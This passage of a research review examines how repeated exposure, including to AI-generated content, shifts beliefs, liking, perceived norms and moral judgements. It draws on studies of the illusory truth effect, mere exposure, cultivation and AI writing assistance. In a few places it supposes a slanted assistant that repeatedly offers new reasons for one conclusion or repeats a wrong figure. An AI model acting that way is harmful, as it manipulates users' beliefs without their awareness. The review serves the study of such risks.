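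Other follow-ups are shorter. In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik had 1,293 adults discuss a political issue with GPT-4 and answer questions again 10 to 21 days later. They instructed the model to challenge a participant's view, reinforce it or stay neutral. Being challenged lowered people's confidence in their belief by about 4 percentage points, and the effect persisted. Reinforcement had a less reliable effect, and it had none according to the abstract of a related preprint, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*.

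That asymmetry would be good news if it held over many conversations, because many people worry that chatbots harden users' views by agreeing with them. But it may arise simply because people who are already confident have little room to move up the scale, or because they have heard the supporting arguments many times before. We also can't infer the effect of a hundred agreeable conversations from the effect of one.

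Two further studies of AI conversations found effects that lasted beyond the session. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports that a chatbot reduced polarization by 20 percentage points and that the effects lasted a month. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift in the *Nature* experiment on the US election remained weeks later.

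These conversations don't establish that AI influence generally has a high carry-over or that everyday exposures will accumulate. They demanded attention, which is probably part of why their effects lasted. Hill and colleagues argue that people store a changed opinion mainly when they think a message through, which someone who skims a summary or scrolls past a post is unlikely to do. They also describe an experiment by Mitchell in which participants learned one new position of a fictitious candidate each week. In participants' evaluations, the latest position mostly overrode the earlier ones, which is close to the opposite of accumulation.

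A large immediate effect does not necessarily last. In the advertising data, initial effects were larger in the lower-level races but decayed faster. The same was true among less educated voters in the presidential race. A lab that measured only the immediate effect of its model's answers could estimate b, though possibly too high, but could not estimate r.

### Effects that grow later

In all the cases so far, the effect of a single exposure is largest at the start. The sleeper effect is a proposed exception, in which a message becomes more persuasive with time. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues found that American soldiers had moved further towards the message of an army film nine weeks after seeing it than five days after. The usual explanation involves a discounting cue, something that makes people distrust a message, such as a disreputable source. If the distrust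 fades faster than the message, the message gains influence.

A shift in attitude can appear late if the effects of a post and its warning fade at different rates. Suppose a post moves an office worker's attitude by 0.10 SD, and 98% of that effect carries over each day. A warning beneath the post moves her back by 0.10 SD, but only 90% of its effect carries over each day. On the first day the two effects cancel, so a single-exposure test that day would record no shift. Nineteen days later, most of the warning's effect has gone and she has shifted by about 0.05 SD. After three months, little of either effect is left.

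It is doubtful that the sleeper effect happens much in practice. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran seven replications with 656 people in total and never found it. They found only that messages from credible sources lost influence over time when people were unprepared to argue back. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, later obtained the sleeper effect reliably over 16 experiments and a replication of earlier work, but only under particular conditions. For instance, participants had to note the important arguments, which few people do when scrolling through a feed, and the cue to discount the message worked when it came after the message.

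The idea still has some support. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes research by Zhou and colleagues in which headlines that opened with words such as "Warning!" made readers more sceptical at first but more believing later. "AI-generated" labels could work similarly if people remember a claim but forget that it was labelled. That possibility is a good reason to add an inexpensive delayed survey to a study of labels, but given the failed replications, it does not justify expecting hidden effects wherever an immediate test finds none.

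## Does repetition make things better liked or more believed?

Repetition can do both, at least in experiments. People tend to like an unfamiliar shape or word slightly more after seeing it several times (the mere-exposure effect), and to judge a statement truer when they have read it before (the illusory truth effect). Neither effect requires an argument or new evidence, so either could produce drift even when the content isn't persuasive. The office worker might skim a summary about rent control, remember none of its reasons and still find its claims a little more believable next time. The research on belief is more useful here because researchers have tested the effect with whole sentences, many repetitions and delays of a month, although most of the sentences are trivia.

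### Liking

The social psychologist Robert Zajonc named the mere-exposure effect in 1968. He had found that common words tend to have more pleasant meanings than rare ones, but this might only mean that people talk more about pleasant things, so he ran experiments that controlled how often people saw each item. In one, participants read invented words aloud up to 25 times each, believing they were Turkish adjectives, and then guessed how good or bad each word's meaning was. In others, participants looked at Chinese-style characters or photographs of men's faces. Participants generally gave higher ratings to whatever they had seen more often.

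Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, count more than 100 experiments with the same general result. One exception, reported in The Psychologist, is a study of faces that found no effect. The study's researchers wonder whether participants were reluctant to say they liked or disliked a stranger based on looks alone.

A 2017 meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues, which pooled 268 curves from 81 articles, found that liking rose with repetition at first and later fell, except for sounds. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, report that liking peaked at about 62 exposures in that meta-analysis, and they cite another, on advertising, in which attitudes improved for only about 10. The turning point evidently depends on the material, so neither number is a safe guide to how many AI-generated posts a person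 can see before tiring of them.

Zajonc's materials were well chosen for isolating repetition, since nobody has a history with an invented adjective. But his results may not apply to a topic like rent control, on which people already have opinions. A landlord reading about it for the fiftieth time has a view, and each article also reminds him why he holds it. Mrkva and Van Boven note that exposure increases liking less for things people dislike than for neutral or pleasant things. They explain this by salience, or how much something stands out from its surroundings. In their experiments, frequent exposure made things more salient and made people's evaluations both warmer and more extreme. Both changes improve evaluations of pleasant things, but for something a person dislikes, the more extreme reaction could cancel out the added warmth.

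The effect of exposure may also depend mainly on how often people see something relative to other things. Mrkva and Van Boven compared earlier experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times each and rated them from −3 to 3. Average liking was 0.77 when other characters in the slideshow appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. Those experiments also differed in other ways, so the researchers varied relative and absolute exposure separately in a new experiment. People liked an item more when they had seen it more often than the other items, but the absolute number of times they had seen it had no significant effect.

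Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis supports this, finding a moderate effect when people saw many items mixed together and no significant effect when they saw only one. Montoya and colleagues later found the rise and fall in both kinds of experiment, so the question isn't settled. If liking depends on relative exposure, a large volume of AI-generated content about everything would do little to make any one thing more popular. An assistant that often mentioned one brand of running shoe and rarely mentioned its rivals would be more likely to cause drift.

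### Belief

Hasher and colleagues first reported the illusory truth effect in 1977. They asked people to rate the truth of plausible statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"), in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and their ratings rose from session to session, by about as much for false statements as for true ones.

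In a typical experiment today, participants read a set of statements obscure enough that few people know which are true. They do an easy task with each one, such as sorting it by topic. Minutes, days or weeks later, they rate the truth of a mix of those statements and new ones. The illusory truth effect is the average rating of the repeated statements minus the average rating of the new ones.

The most common explanation is ease of processing, or fluency. A sentence is easier to take in the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. Some support comes from experiments without repetition. *Assessing the truth effect’s reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025) describes one in which people more often judged statements true when the colour of the text made them easier to read.

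Another account, Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory, emphasises coherence in memory. Someone who reads that the capybara is the largest marsupial forms a link between "capybara" and "marsupial". When she reads the sentence again, the existing link makes its parts seem to belong together, and she takes this as a sign that it is true. The two accounts are compatible, because a sentence whose parts fit together is also easier to process.

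Trusting familiar claims is often reasonable. People can get a fact wrong in many ways but right in only one, so the correct version tends to turn up more often than any particular error. This reasoning fails when the repetitions all come from one source, such as an assistant that gives the same wrong figure every time someone asks.

### How large is the effect, and what weakens it?

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44), where g is the difference between repeated and new statements in SDs. The estimate includes a correction for small studies, which report larger effects than big ones in this field, probably in part because small studies that find nothing tend to remain unpublished.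 It applies to a single earlier exposure, since they left out experiments in which people saw a statement several times before the test.

The effect is real, but its size is less certain than the interval suggests. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, planned a meta-analysis but abandoned it because many papers omitted the necessary figures. Ye and colleagues ran one by estimating the missing figures, including the standard deviations for 136 of the 366 results. The overall effect ranged from 0.35 to 0.44, depending on their assumptions about those figures. An uncorrected analysis from the Truth Effect Database (TED) gives 0.70, but it covers only studies with openly available data and is described there as illustrative.

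The effect also varies widely between people. In TED, with all ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, repetition raises ratings by 0.08 on average, with an SD of 0.10 across people. If individual effects follow a bell curve, about one person in five finds repeated statements less believable than new ones. These people are hard to identify. Calio and colleagues measured the effect twice in 166 people, about a week apart, and a person's first result hardly predicted the second. They attribute this mostly to unreliable measurement. A lab could therefore use this procedure to estimate an average across many users, but not to find the users who are most easily influenced.

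The effect of repetition depends heavily on what people do when they first see or hear a statement. In the meta-analysis, the effect was 0.47 when they only read or heard it and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task with it. When they had to judge whether it was true, the effect fell to 0.10, with an interval that includes zero. Hill and colleagues suggested that political messages last mainly when people think them through, but here careful thought seems to protect people. The effect was still 0.39 for statements that people saw for five seconds or less, so the office worker's habit of skimming may protect her from an argument but leave her open to the effect of repetition.

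Judging the truth of everything they read would tire people, and the protection it gives against the effect of repetition may not last. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which it disappeared after about two days. General warnings that some statements were false made no detectable difference, whether people received them before first reading the statements or before the final test. Warnings that a particular statement was false, or that its source was unreliable, reduced the effect and could even reverse it. Labels on false statements showed no reliable benefit, but this is based on only five results. An "AI-generated" label doesn't indicate that the content is false, so it would probably do little to weaken the effect.

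The effect was also smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41). Ye and colleagues suggest that the look of a social media post may put readers on their guard. An assistant's answer usually looks more like an ordinary statement than a headline, so its effect may be closer to the larger figure, but no experiment in the meta-analysis establishes this.

### Repeating the gist

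A person who uses AI every day will rarely read the same sentence twice, so it matters whether the effect of repetition depends on repeating the exact words or only the meaning.

Most experiments repeat statements word for word. Ye and colleagues found 350 such results, with an average effect of 0.36, and only 16 in which the second version kept the gist but changed the wording, with an average of 0.63. This suggests that changing the words does not remove the effect. Both explanations predict this, because a claim can become easier to grasp, or more coherent, without its wording becoming familiar. The results do not show that paraphrase has a stronger effect than exact repetition, because the interval for the paraphrase average runs from 0.35 to 0.91 and the difference was not significant once the researchers adjusted for other features of the studies.

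Paraphrase might also avoid a drawback of exact repetition. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made readers believe the claim more, but it also made them suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief. Readers might be slower to notice that a claim is being repeated if it appears in different words on different days, but this is only a guess, since the experiment did not vary the wording to test this.

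Repeated statements have to convey the same meaning for the effect to occur, according to earlier work that Ye and colleagues discuss. Suppose an assistant tells the office worker on Monday that rent caps protect older tenants, on Wednesday that they reduce evictions and on Friday that they keep schools stable. It has favored rent caps three times without repeating a statement. Over a long period, a slanted assistant would probably behave this way, finding new reasons for the same conclusion. The research on gist provides much less evidence about this behavior than about repeating one claim in new words.

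### More repetitions

Hassan and Barber ran two experiments to find out what happens when people see the same statement many times. Participants rated how interesting they found a series of trivia statements, some of which kept coming back within a session of about an hour. A week later, they rated the truth of those statements and of new ones from 1 to 6. The average ratings were as follows:

| Times seen in the first session | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (57 people) |
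|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first viewing raised belief by 0.62 points, and the next 26 together raised it by 0.61. Differences among 9, 18 and 27 viewings were not statistically significant. Hassan and Barber conclude that belief rises logarithmically, so each doubling of the number of viewings adds roughly the same amount. Belief would then keep rising without limit, but each further viewing would soon add too little to matter. With so few participants, though, the data can't show whether belief keeps rising slowly or stops.

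In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel spread repetitions over two weeks and sent them by text message, which is closer to how people usually encounter repeated claims than seeing one 27 times in an hour of trivia on a screen. For 15 days, American participants received five statements a day and rated how interesting each one was. On day 16, 435 of them rated the truth of ten key statements, which they had by then seen 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting the final survey.

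Belief again rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of viewings. Each doubling added about 0.25 points on a six-point scale, so statements seen 16 times scored about one point higher than statements seen for the first time. (The paper describes 0.25 as the gain per unit of natural logarithm, which would make the total about 0.7, but its statistical model uses doublings.) True statements scored 0.93 points higher than false ones on average. By these estimates, a false statement seen 16 times seemed about as believable as a true one seen for the first time. That comparison depends on only five true and five false statements, all trivia, and other statements could give a different result.

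This is the best evidence that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. People read the messages during their ordinary lives, about as often as someone might see a claim in a feed. Spacing the repetitions several days apart rather than on consecutive days made no detectable difference. The procedure was still artificial in one respect, because participants earned money for replying, so they had reason to read every message.

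If each doubling of exposures continued to add a quarter of a point, someone who had already heard a claim 100 times would need to hear it 100 more times to gain another quarter point. Repetition by AI systems should therefore have less effect on the familiar claims of an old political argument than on claims that are new to people, such as an allegation about a little-known candidate or a supposed side effect of a new drug.

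### How long it lasts

Across the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, the effect of repetition on belief did not decline steadily with time. It averaged 0.46 when the test followed immediately and 0.25 when more than a week had passed, but the differences between delays formed no consistent pattern once the researchers accounted for other features of the studies. Such comparisons are weak because studies with long delays also tend to differ in their statements, tasks and participants.

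Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, varied the delay between seeing a statement and rating its truth within a single experiment. British participants sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, then rated a different quarter of them, mixed with new statements, at each of four times. The analysis included 567 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, repeated statements scored 0.67 points higher than new ones immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month.

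About two fifths of the effect disappeared within a day, but about a fifth remained after a month. The effect faded quickly at first and then more slowly. If it had kept shrinking by two fifths each day, only about 2% would have remained after a week, but 40% did. After the first week, it took more than three weeks to fall by half. The effects of political ads also dropped quickly and then faded slowly, and in the carry-over model, mainly the slow-fading part accumulates.

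A week after one viewing, Hassan and Barber's participants rated repeated statements 0.5 to 0.6 points higher. This was about twice the difference that Henderson and colleagues found after the same delay, and on a slightly shorter scale. The small samples in Hassan and Barber's study may fully explain the larger effect, but the task could also have contributed. Henderson and colleagues point out in their systematic map that asking people how interesting a statement is may imply that it is true. The text-message study used the same task, so its estimates may also be somewhat high.

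Nobody in these experiments rated a statement a month after seeing it many times. The final test came a day or so after the last text message, and a week after the sessions with 27 repetitions. Frequent repetition may make a belief both stronger at first and slower to fade. If so, the results for one exposure would understate how much the effect could build up. The only way to find out is to follow people for longer.

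### Does the effect reach opinions?

Repetition can make people more inclined to accept a false claim even when they know better. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment in which it had this effect for the claim that the fastest land animal is the leopard. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook report that repetition raises belief in implausible statements as well as plausible ones. Ye and colleagues note that results for extremely implausible statements have been less consistent.

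For a long time, the evidence that repetition makes opinions seem truer was weaker than it looked. A 1989 study by Arkes and colleagues found a pattern that seemed to include social and political opinions, but the crucial statistical test narrowly missed significance. Riesthuis and Woods (2023) report in *That's just like, your opinion, man* that around 55 later articles nevertheless cite the study as evidence that repetition has this effect on opinions.

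In three experiments with 552 participants, Riesthuis and Woods tested whether repeating opinions makes them seem truer. They used factual statements, general opinions such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s", and social and political opinions, such as that the death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime. In the first two experiments, participants decided whether each statement was worded as a fact or as an opinion, played Tetris for five minutes and then rated the truth of repeated and new statements from 1 to 7. Repetition made factual statements seem truer but had no detectable effect on either kind of opinion. The average effects on opinions were also reliably smaller than 0.2 points, the smallest change the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

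In the third experiment, participants sorted the same statements by topic instead. This time repeated statements scored 0.12 points higher than new ones, whether they were general opinions, political opinions or true factual statements. The effects were small and only just significant. They suggest that repetition can affect how people rate opinions, and that noticing a statement is an opinion may protect against this. Sorting facts from opinions may instead have made participants more critical. The evidence for either explanation is indirect, because the researchers compared separate experiments rather than randomly assigning people to the two tasks.

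The first two experiments also seemed to show a reversal. When Riesthuis and Woods counted only the repeated general opinions that a participant had correctly identified as opinions, these scored 0.21 to 0.24 points lower than new ones. This selection may have produced the difference even if repetition had no effect. People probably identify as opinions the statements that seem least factual to them, and the analysis compared these with all the new statements, including the more factual-sounding ones.

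The topic-sorting experiment is arguably the closer match to everyday exposure to AI, because people who glance at a search summary do not usually stop to ask which of its sentences are opinions. An assistant's even tone might make opinions harder to notice than they would be in a newspaper column with the writer's name and photograph at the top. But the effect was small, at 0.12 points after five minutes, and no one in these experiments rated the opinions again a week later.

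### From single statements to attitudes

Participants in these studies rated the truth of individual statements. Even in the experiments on opinions, they rated how truthful a sentence was, not whether they supported the death penalty, for example. Ye and colleagues excluded studies that asked about agreement instead of truth. Henderson, Simons and Barr doubt that their own results extend to dearly held beliefs. Of the 181 studies in the systematic map, 75% used trivia.

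The same change in belief can also move attitudes in different directions. Suppose repetition makes the office worker surer that her city built fewer flats last year. She might conclude that tenants need protection while homes are scarce, or that the city should avoid rent caps because they could discourage building. To predict her attitude, researchers would need to know which beliefs it depends on and what she thinks follows from them.

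In an experiment by Henderson and colleagues, seeing a trivia statement once still raised belief in it by about 0.10 SD a month later. That is about three times the shift in political attitudes that Kalla found after eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but we would expect this gap if people give up a guess about polo or giraffes more readily than a view about economic policy.

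The usual procedure may also enlarge the effect. Participants see repeated and new statements together, so the repeated ones may feel familiar partly by contrast. Hassan and Barber mixed old and new statements because they expected this to make the effect easier to detect. Ye and colleagues found only five results where one group saw only repeated statements and another saw only new ones. These results averaged 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is compatible with no effect and with one larger than the overall average.

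Some evidence suggests that contrast doesn't fully explain the effect of repetition. If familiar statements made new ones look doubtful by comparison, ratings of new statements should have risen as the familiar ones faded from memory, but they stayed between 4.12 and 4.14 throughout the month-long experiment. The experiment can't rule out that contrast raised the ratings of repeated statements.

The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar claims matters for AI because a popular assistant may repeat its claims to nearly everyone, on every subject they ask about. Once everything the assistant tells them is equally familiar, people may adjust, which would shrink the effect of repetition, unless they respond to familiarity itself rather than to how familiar a claim feels next to others. The experiments justify expecting people to find an unchallenged factual claim somewhat more believable after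 meeting it a few times, especially if they knew little about the subject beforehand. To learn whether their attitudes also change, researchers would have to compare people who often meet a claim with people who never do, and ask both groups about the related policy as well as the claim.

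## How does repeated exposure change what seems normal?

Repeated exposure can make an opinion seem more widely held than it is and wrongdoing seem slightly less wrong. A shift in perceived norms can matter even when a person's own attitude stays the same, because people often go along with what they think is common despite private doubts.

People can't see a norm directly, so they infer it. *Norm perception as a vehicle for social change* (Tankard and Paluck, 2016) describes three kinds of information people use: the behaviour of individuals, summaries about a group, and signals from institutions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* gives an example of each for same-sex marriage: a friend saying he approves of it, a survey finding that 62% of Americans support it, and a Supreme Court ruling in its favour.

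People keep revising these inferences as they notice more. Prentice and Paluck's *Social change via social norms* describes hotel guests who wonder whether others reuse their towels, so they look at the piles on the housekeeping cart and perhaps ask a colleague who is staying there. Each glance is a small exposure that adds to their impression of what other guests do. Tankard and Paluck note that people's perceptions of how others around them behave are rarely accurate.

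AI-generated content could supply all three kinds of information. A synthetic post looks like one person's opinion, and a search summary may state, for example, that most tenants want a rent cap. An assistant might also act somewhat like an institution if users take what it presents as normal to be what society accepts, though this is speculative.

### Norms can move while attitudes stay put

The US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage let researchers measure perceived norms and attitudes separately. Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck ran an experiment with more than 1,600 people, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some read that the Court would probably rule in favour, and others read that it probably wouldn't. Those who expected a favourable ruling thought the public was more supportive and were more supportive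 themselves.

*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) also reports a survey of 1,063 people, conducted in five waves before and after the real ruling. Perceived public support for gay marriage rose, but personal attitudes did not change. Tankard suggests that other views, such as religious ones, hold people's opinions in place. The experiment may also have measured a brief reaction to an article participants had just read.

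This second study had no control group, because nearly everyone heard about the ruling. People may have learned about public opinion from the Court itself or from the coverage and celebrations that followed. The Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion helps to separate these explanations. For *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues surveyed Americans before a draft of the decision leaked, after the leak and after the official decision. If people had treated the Court as a guide to public opinion, they should have perceived less support for abortion. They perceived more, though their personal opinions were not directly affected. Clark and colleagues attribute this to extensive coverage of opposition to the decision, which seems to have mattered more than the Court's position.

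Attitudes might still follow over a longer period. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* reports that anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had legalised same-sex marriage themselves. But some of those states may have legalised it because attitudes there were already changing.

A much longer exposure also changed some answers but not others. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck reports a year-long experiment in Rwanda, where radio had helped to incite the 1994 genocide. A new soap opera, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), told of two communities that slide into violence and of characters who resist it. Paluck matched 12 communities in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to hear *Musekeweya* and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Forty adults from each community gathered every month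 to hear four 20-minute episodes, or about 16 hours over the year.

The programme's explicit lessons had almost no effect. Its listeners were no more likely than the control group to believe that mass violence grows out of small acts or that bystanders share responsibility, and they were slightly less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma. But the answers that Paluck classes as social norms did change. After a year of the programme, someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within their own group had about a 40% chance. Listeners also agreed more that people should voice disagreement and talk about traumatic experiences.

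Two details weaken the contrast. Some belief scores had little room to rise, since the control group already averaged 3.65 out of 4 on whether marriage between groups contributes to peace. Also, most of the norm items were about the respondent's own conduct or principles, such as "It is naive to trust". Only one, "There is mistrust in my community", was plainly about other people, and responses to it did not change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the programme changed listeners' rules of conduct more than their explanations of violence, but weaker evidence that they revised their estimates of what their neighbours thought.

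The group discussions show some signs of such a revision. In the groups that had heard *Musekeweya*, 27% of comments said that a mixed marriage sets an example for the community, compared with 5.7% in the control groups. When researchers asked about local mistrust in front of neighbours, 39% of the control groups' comments denied that there was any, compared with 7% in the *Musekeweya* groups. Members of these groups had listened together for a year, so they knew that the others had heard the same story. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer alone doesn't know whether others have read the same thing, which might make private exposure less effective at changing perceived norms.

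### How one voice comes to sound like several

People who hear the same person repeat an opinion tend to conclude that more people hold it. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, gave 177 students comments from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners, all in favour of preserving open space. The students then estimated what percentage of the state's homeowners agreed:

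| What students read | Average estimate of support |
|---|---|
| One comment from one person | 56.9% |
| Three comments from one person | 66.0% |
| One comment from each of three people | 72.2% |

In one experiment by Weaver and colleagues, one person repeating an opinion raised estimates by 9.1 points over a single comment, while three people each giving it once raised them by 15.3. Repetition therefore had about 60% of the effect of adding two more supporters. In a smaller experiment, with 60 students, it had almost the same effect as adding them. Weaver and colleagues conclude that across their studies one person repeating an opinion was on average 90% as influential as three people, but this overstates the effect of repetition because it compares the estimates themselves instead of the increases over a single comment. By the same calculation, a single comment was 79% as influential as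 three people in the larger experiment.

The result held among students who correctly recalled that only one person had spoken, so mistaken memory does not explain it. These students might have reasoned that someone who keeps making a point knows that his group agrees. To test this, Weaver and colleagues showed 305 students an email from a member of a fictitious Belgian party. Some saw the message three times on the page, as though the email program had copied it. They estimated support within the party at 44%, compared with 38% among those who saw it once, even though the copies gave no extra information about anyone's opinion.

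Weaver and colleagues attribute the effect to familiarity, which also helps to explain why repeated statements seem truer. An opinion usually feels familiar because many people have expressed it, but the feeling does not indicate who expressed it. In another of their experiments, students who had read three comments were quicker to recognise related words, such as "tree" and "nature". Those who recognised the words faster also tended to estimate more support, as this explanation predicts, although this link is only a correlation.

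Knowing a group's position protects people from the effect of repetition, but perhaps only briefly. Repetition raised the estimated support for a moderate position on abortion from 43% to 63% when students read about the Belgian party, but had no detectable effect when they read about US Republicans, whose position they knew. At Princeton, where students generally opposed setting up professional schools, one student's repeated support for the idea did not at first change what others thought the student body wanted. It did change their estimates after they had spent about five minutes on an unrelated science article. Those estimates averaged 4.37 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.55 among students who had read a single comment and then the article.

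A likely reason is that people discount a familiar opinion as long as they remember why it is familiar. If so, everyday exposure could have more effect than an immediate test suggests, because hours or days usually pass before anyone asks the office worker what her neighbours think. But the experiments are weak evidence for this, because they used a five-minute delay and groups of about 30 students, and showed each opinion at most three times.

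The estimates were of other people's views. A 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty, cited by Weaver and colleagues, suggests that people's own opinions may be harder to change this way. In that experiment, three arguments from one student persuaded people no more than a single argument did.

### Repetition and moral judgement

Repetition may also affect what people themselves find acceptable. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) reports seven experiments in which people judged a misdeed less severely after reading its description several times. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron then tested this in daily life, with the text-message method that Fazio and colleagues had used for trivia. For 15 days, 607 Americans received five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming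 animals. On day 16, they rated 16 false headlines, half of which they had already seen.

People rated the repeated wrongdoings 1.43 points less unethical on a scale from 0 to 100, or about 79 instead of 81. They did so even though the repeated headlines seemed truer, at 51 points compared with 47, which might be expected to make people condemn the acts more.

Participants also rated the repeated wrongdoings as less unusual and were less angry about them. In the statistical analysis, lower anger accounted for about two thirds of the drop in unethicality ratings, and lower unusualness for about a sixth. The link with unusualness involves perceived norms. People may confuse how often they read about something with how often it happens, and then treat what is common as less wrong. However, participants gave all of these ratings in the same survey, so the analysis can't establish which reaction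 caused which. For example, someone might call an act less unusual because it no longer makes them angry.

The more often people saw a headline, the less unethical they rated the wrongdoing it described, though each extra view had a smaller effect. The researchers estimated that each doubling of views lowered the unethicality rating by about 0.55 points, so a headline seen 16 times scored about 2.2 points below a new one. If that rate held, it would take more than fifty doublings to lower a rating from 80 to 50. As Pillai and colleagues say, repetition is unlikely to make these acts seem right. It may matter more for behaviour that people already consider borderline, where a point or two could change what they tolerate, but the researchers did not test this.

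None of the headlines excused the companies, so even critical news can weaken condemnation. A feed that presents some behaviour as ordinary would also suggest that others approve of it. The experiment did not estimate how much that would add to the effect.

### Television and the mean world

These experiments lasted from a few minutes to a year. Cultivation research studies the effects of decades of exposure. George Gerbner, who began this work in the 1970s, was less interested in any one programme's effect than in patterns that recur across thousands of hours of television. He claimed that people who watch a lot of it come to see the real world as more like the one on screen. Heavy viewers were more likely than light viewers to say they would be afraid to walk alone in their neighbourhood at night, and Gerbner and colleagues called their view of the world "mean world syndrome".

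Researchers have since applied the theory to social media. In *Cultivation and social media*, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023) pooled 460 results from 66 independent samples and found an average effect size of 0.123 for the association between social media use and various attitudes and beliefs. If this is a correlation, as is usual in such research, social media use accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers. The association was stronger in studies of specific types of content than in studies of social media use in general.

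An association of this size would be substantial for slow drift if exposure caused it, but it could also arise because people choose what they watch. Those who already think the world is dangerous may prefer crime dramas, and those who live in dangerous areas may stay at home with the television on. In a Toronto study published in 1979, Doob and Macdonald reported that viewing no longer predicted fear once they accounted for neighbourhood crime.

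Media use can also strengthen a belief that then leads people to more of the same media. Cöster and Shehata (2024), in *From Cultivation to Self-Cultivation*, combine this idea of a reinforcing spiral with cultivation. They studied perceptions of crime by analysing Swedish news content and surveying 1,508 people in three waves.

A spiral of this kind would change the arithmetic of accumulation. Suppose each day's push consists of a fixed part b and an extra part that grows with yesterday's shift, because a person who has warmed to a view seeks out more of it. If the extra part is k times yesterday's shift, then

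today's shift = (r + k) × yesterday's shift + b

so the feedback works like extra carry-over, and the ceiling rises from b/(1 − r) to b/(1 − r − k). With a daily push of 0.005 SD and a carry-over of 95%, a k of only 0.02 would raise the ceiling from 0.10 to about 0.17 SD. An experiment that fixes everyone's dose would miss this, since participants cannot seek out more.

Surveys that question the same people twice can check whether the viewing or the attitude came first. In *Genre-Specific Cultivation Effects*, people who watched more television at the first survey had become more fatalistic about preventing cancer by the second, while there was little evidence that fatalism led to more viewing. This makes reverse causation less likely, but it does not rule out a third factor, such as worsening health, that might increase both.

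Comparing years instead of people avoids the problem of individual choice. *Violence in popular U.S. prime time TV dramas* relates annual changes in television violence from 1972 to 2010 to public opinion. More violence on television predicted more fear of crime, even after accounting for national crime rates, but did not predict a change in how much crime people thought there was locally. Drama may have made viewers more afraid without changing how common they thought crime was, which is nearly the reverse of what followed the same-sex marriage ruling. But with fewer than 40 annual observations, anything else that rose and fell with television violence could be responsible.

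Comparisons of heavy and light users can also understate an effect. If television changed the whole culture, light viewers would have picked up some of the change from friends who watched more. The same could happen with AI-generated content, which people quote and forward to others who never use a chatbot.

### AI-written opinions and faked consensus

AI can change how public opinion appears without anyone intending to mislead, because many people now use it to express their own views. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,939 British writers and 11,091 readers. The writers first wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. A model then wrote another version based on a rating, a few bullet points or the writer's original paragraph, and the writers could edit it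 until it reflected their view. Readers rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved.

When writers used AI, they seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a scale from 0 to 100 and 7.8 points more confident. The versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT tested had broadly similar effects. Writers also came to resemble one another, partly because those who had sounded hesitant on their own gained the most. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

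These differences are measured against how people came across in their own writing, which may not match what they think. Someone who struggles to put a firm opinion into words may seem less certain than she is. When writers preferred the AI paragraph, they said about half the time that it reflected their opinion better. But most disliked the idea of AI making their views seem more extreme, so it seems unlikely that the AI version was simply more accurate.

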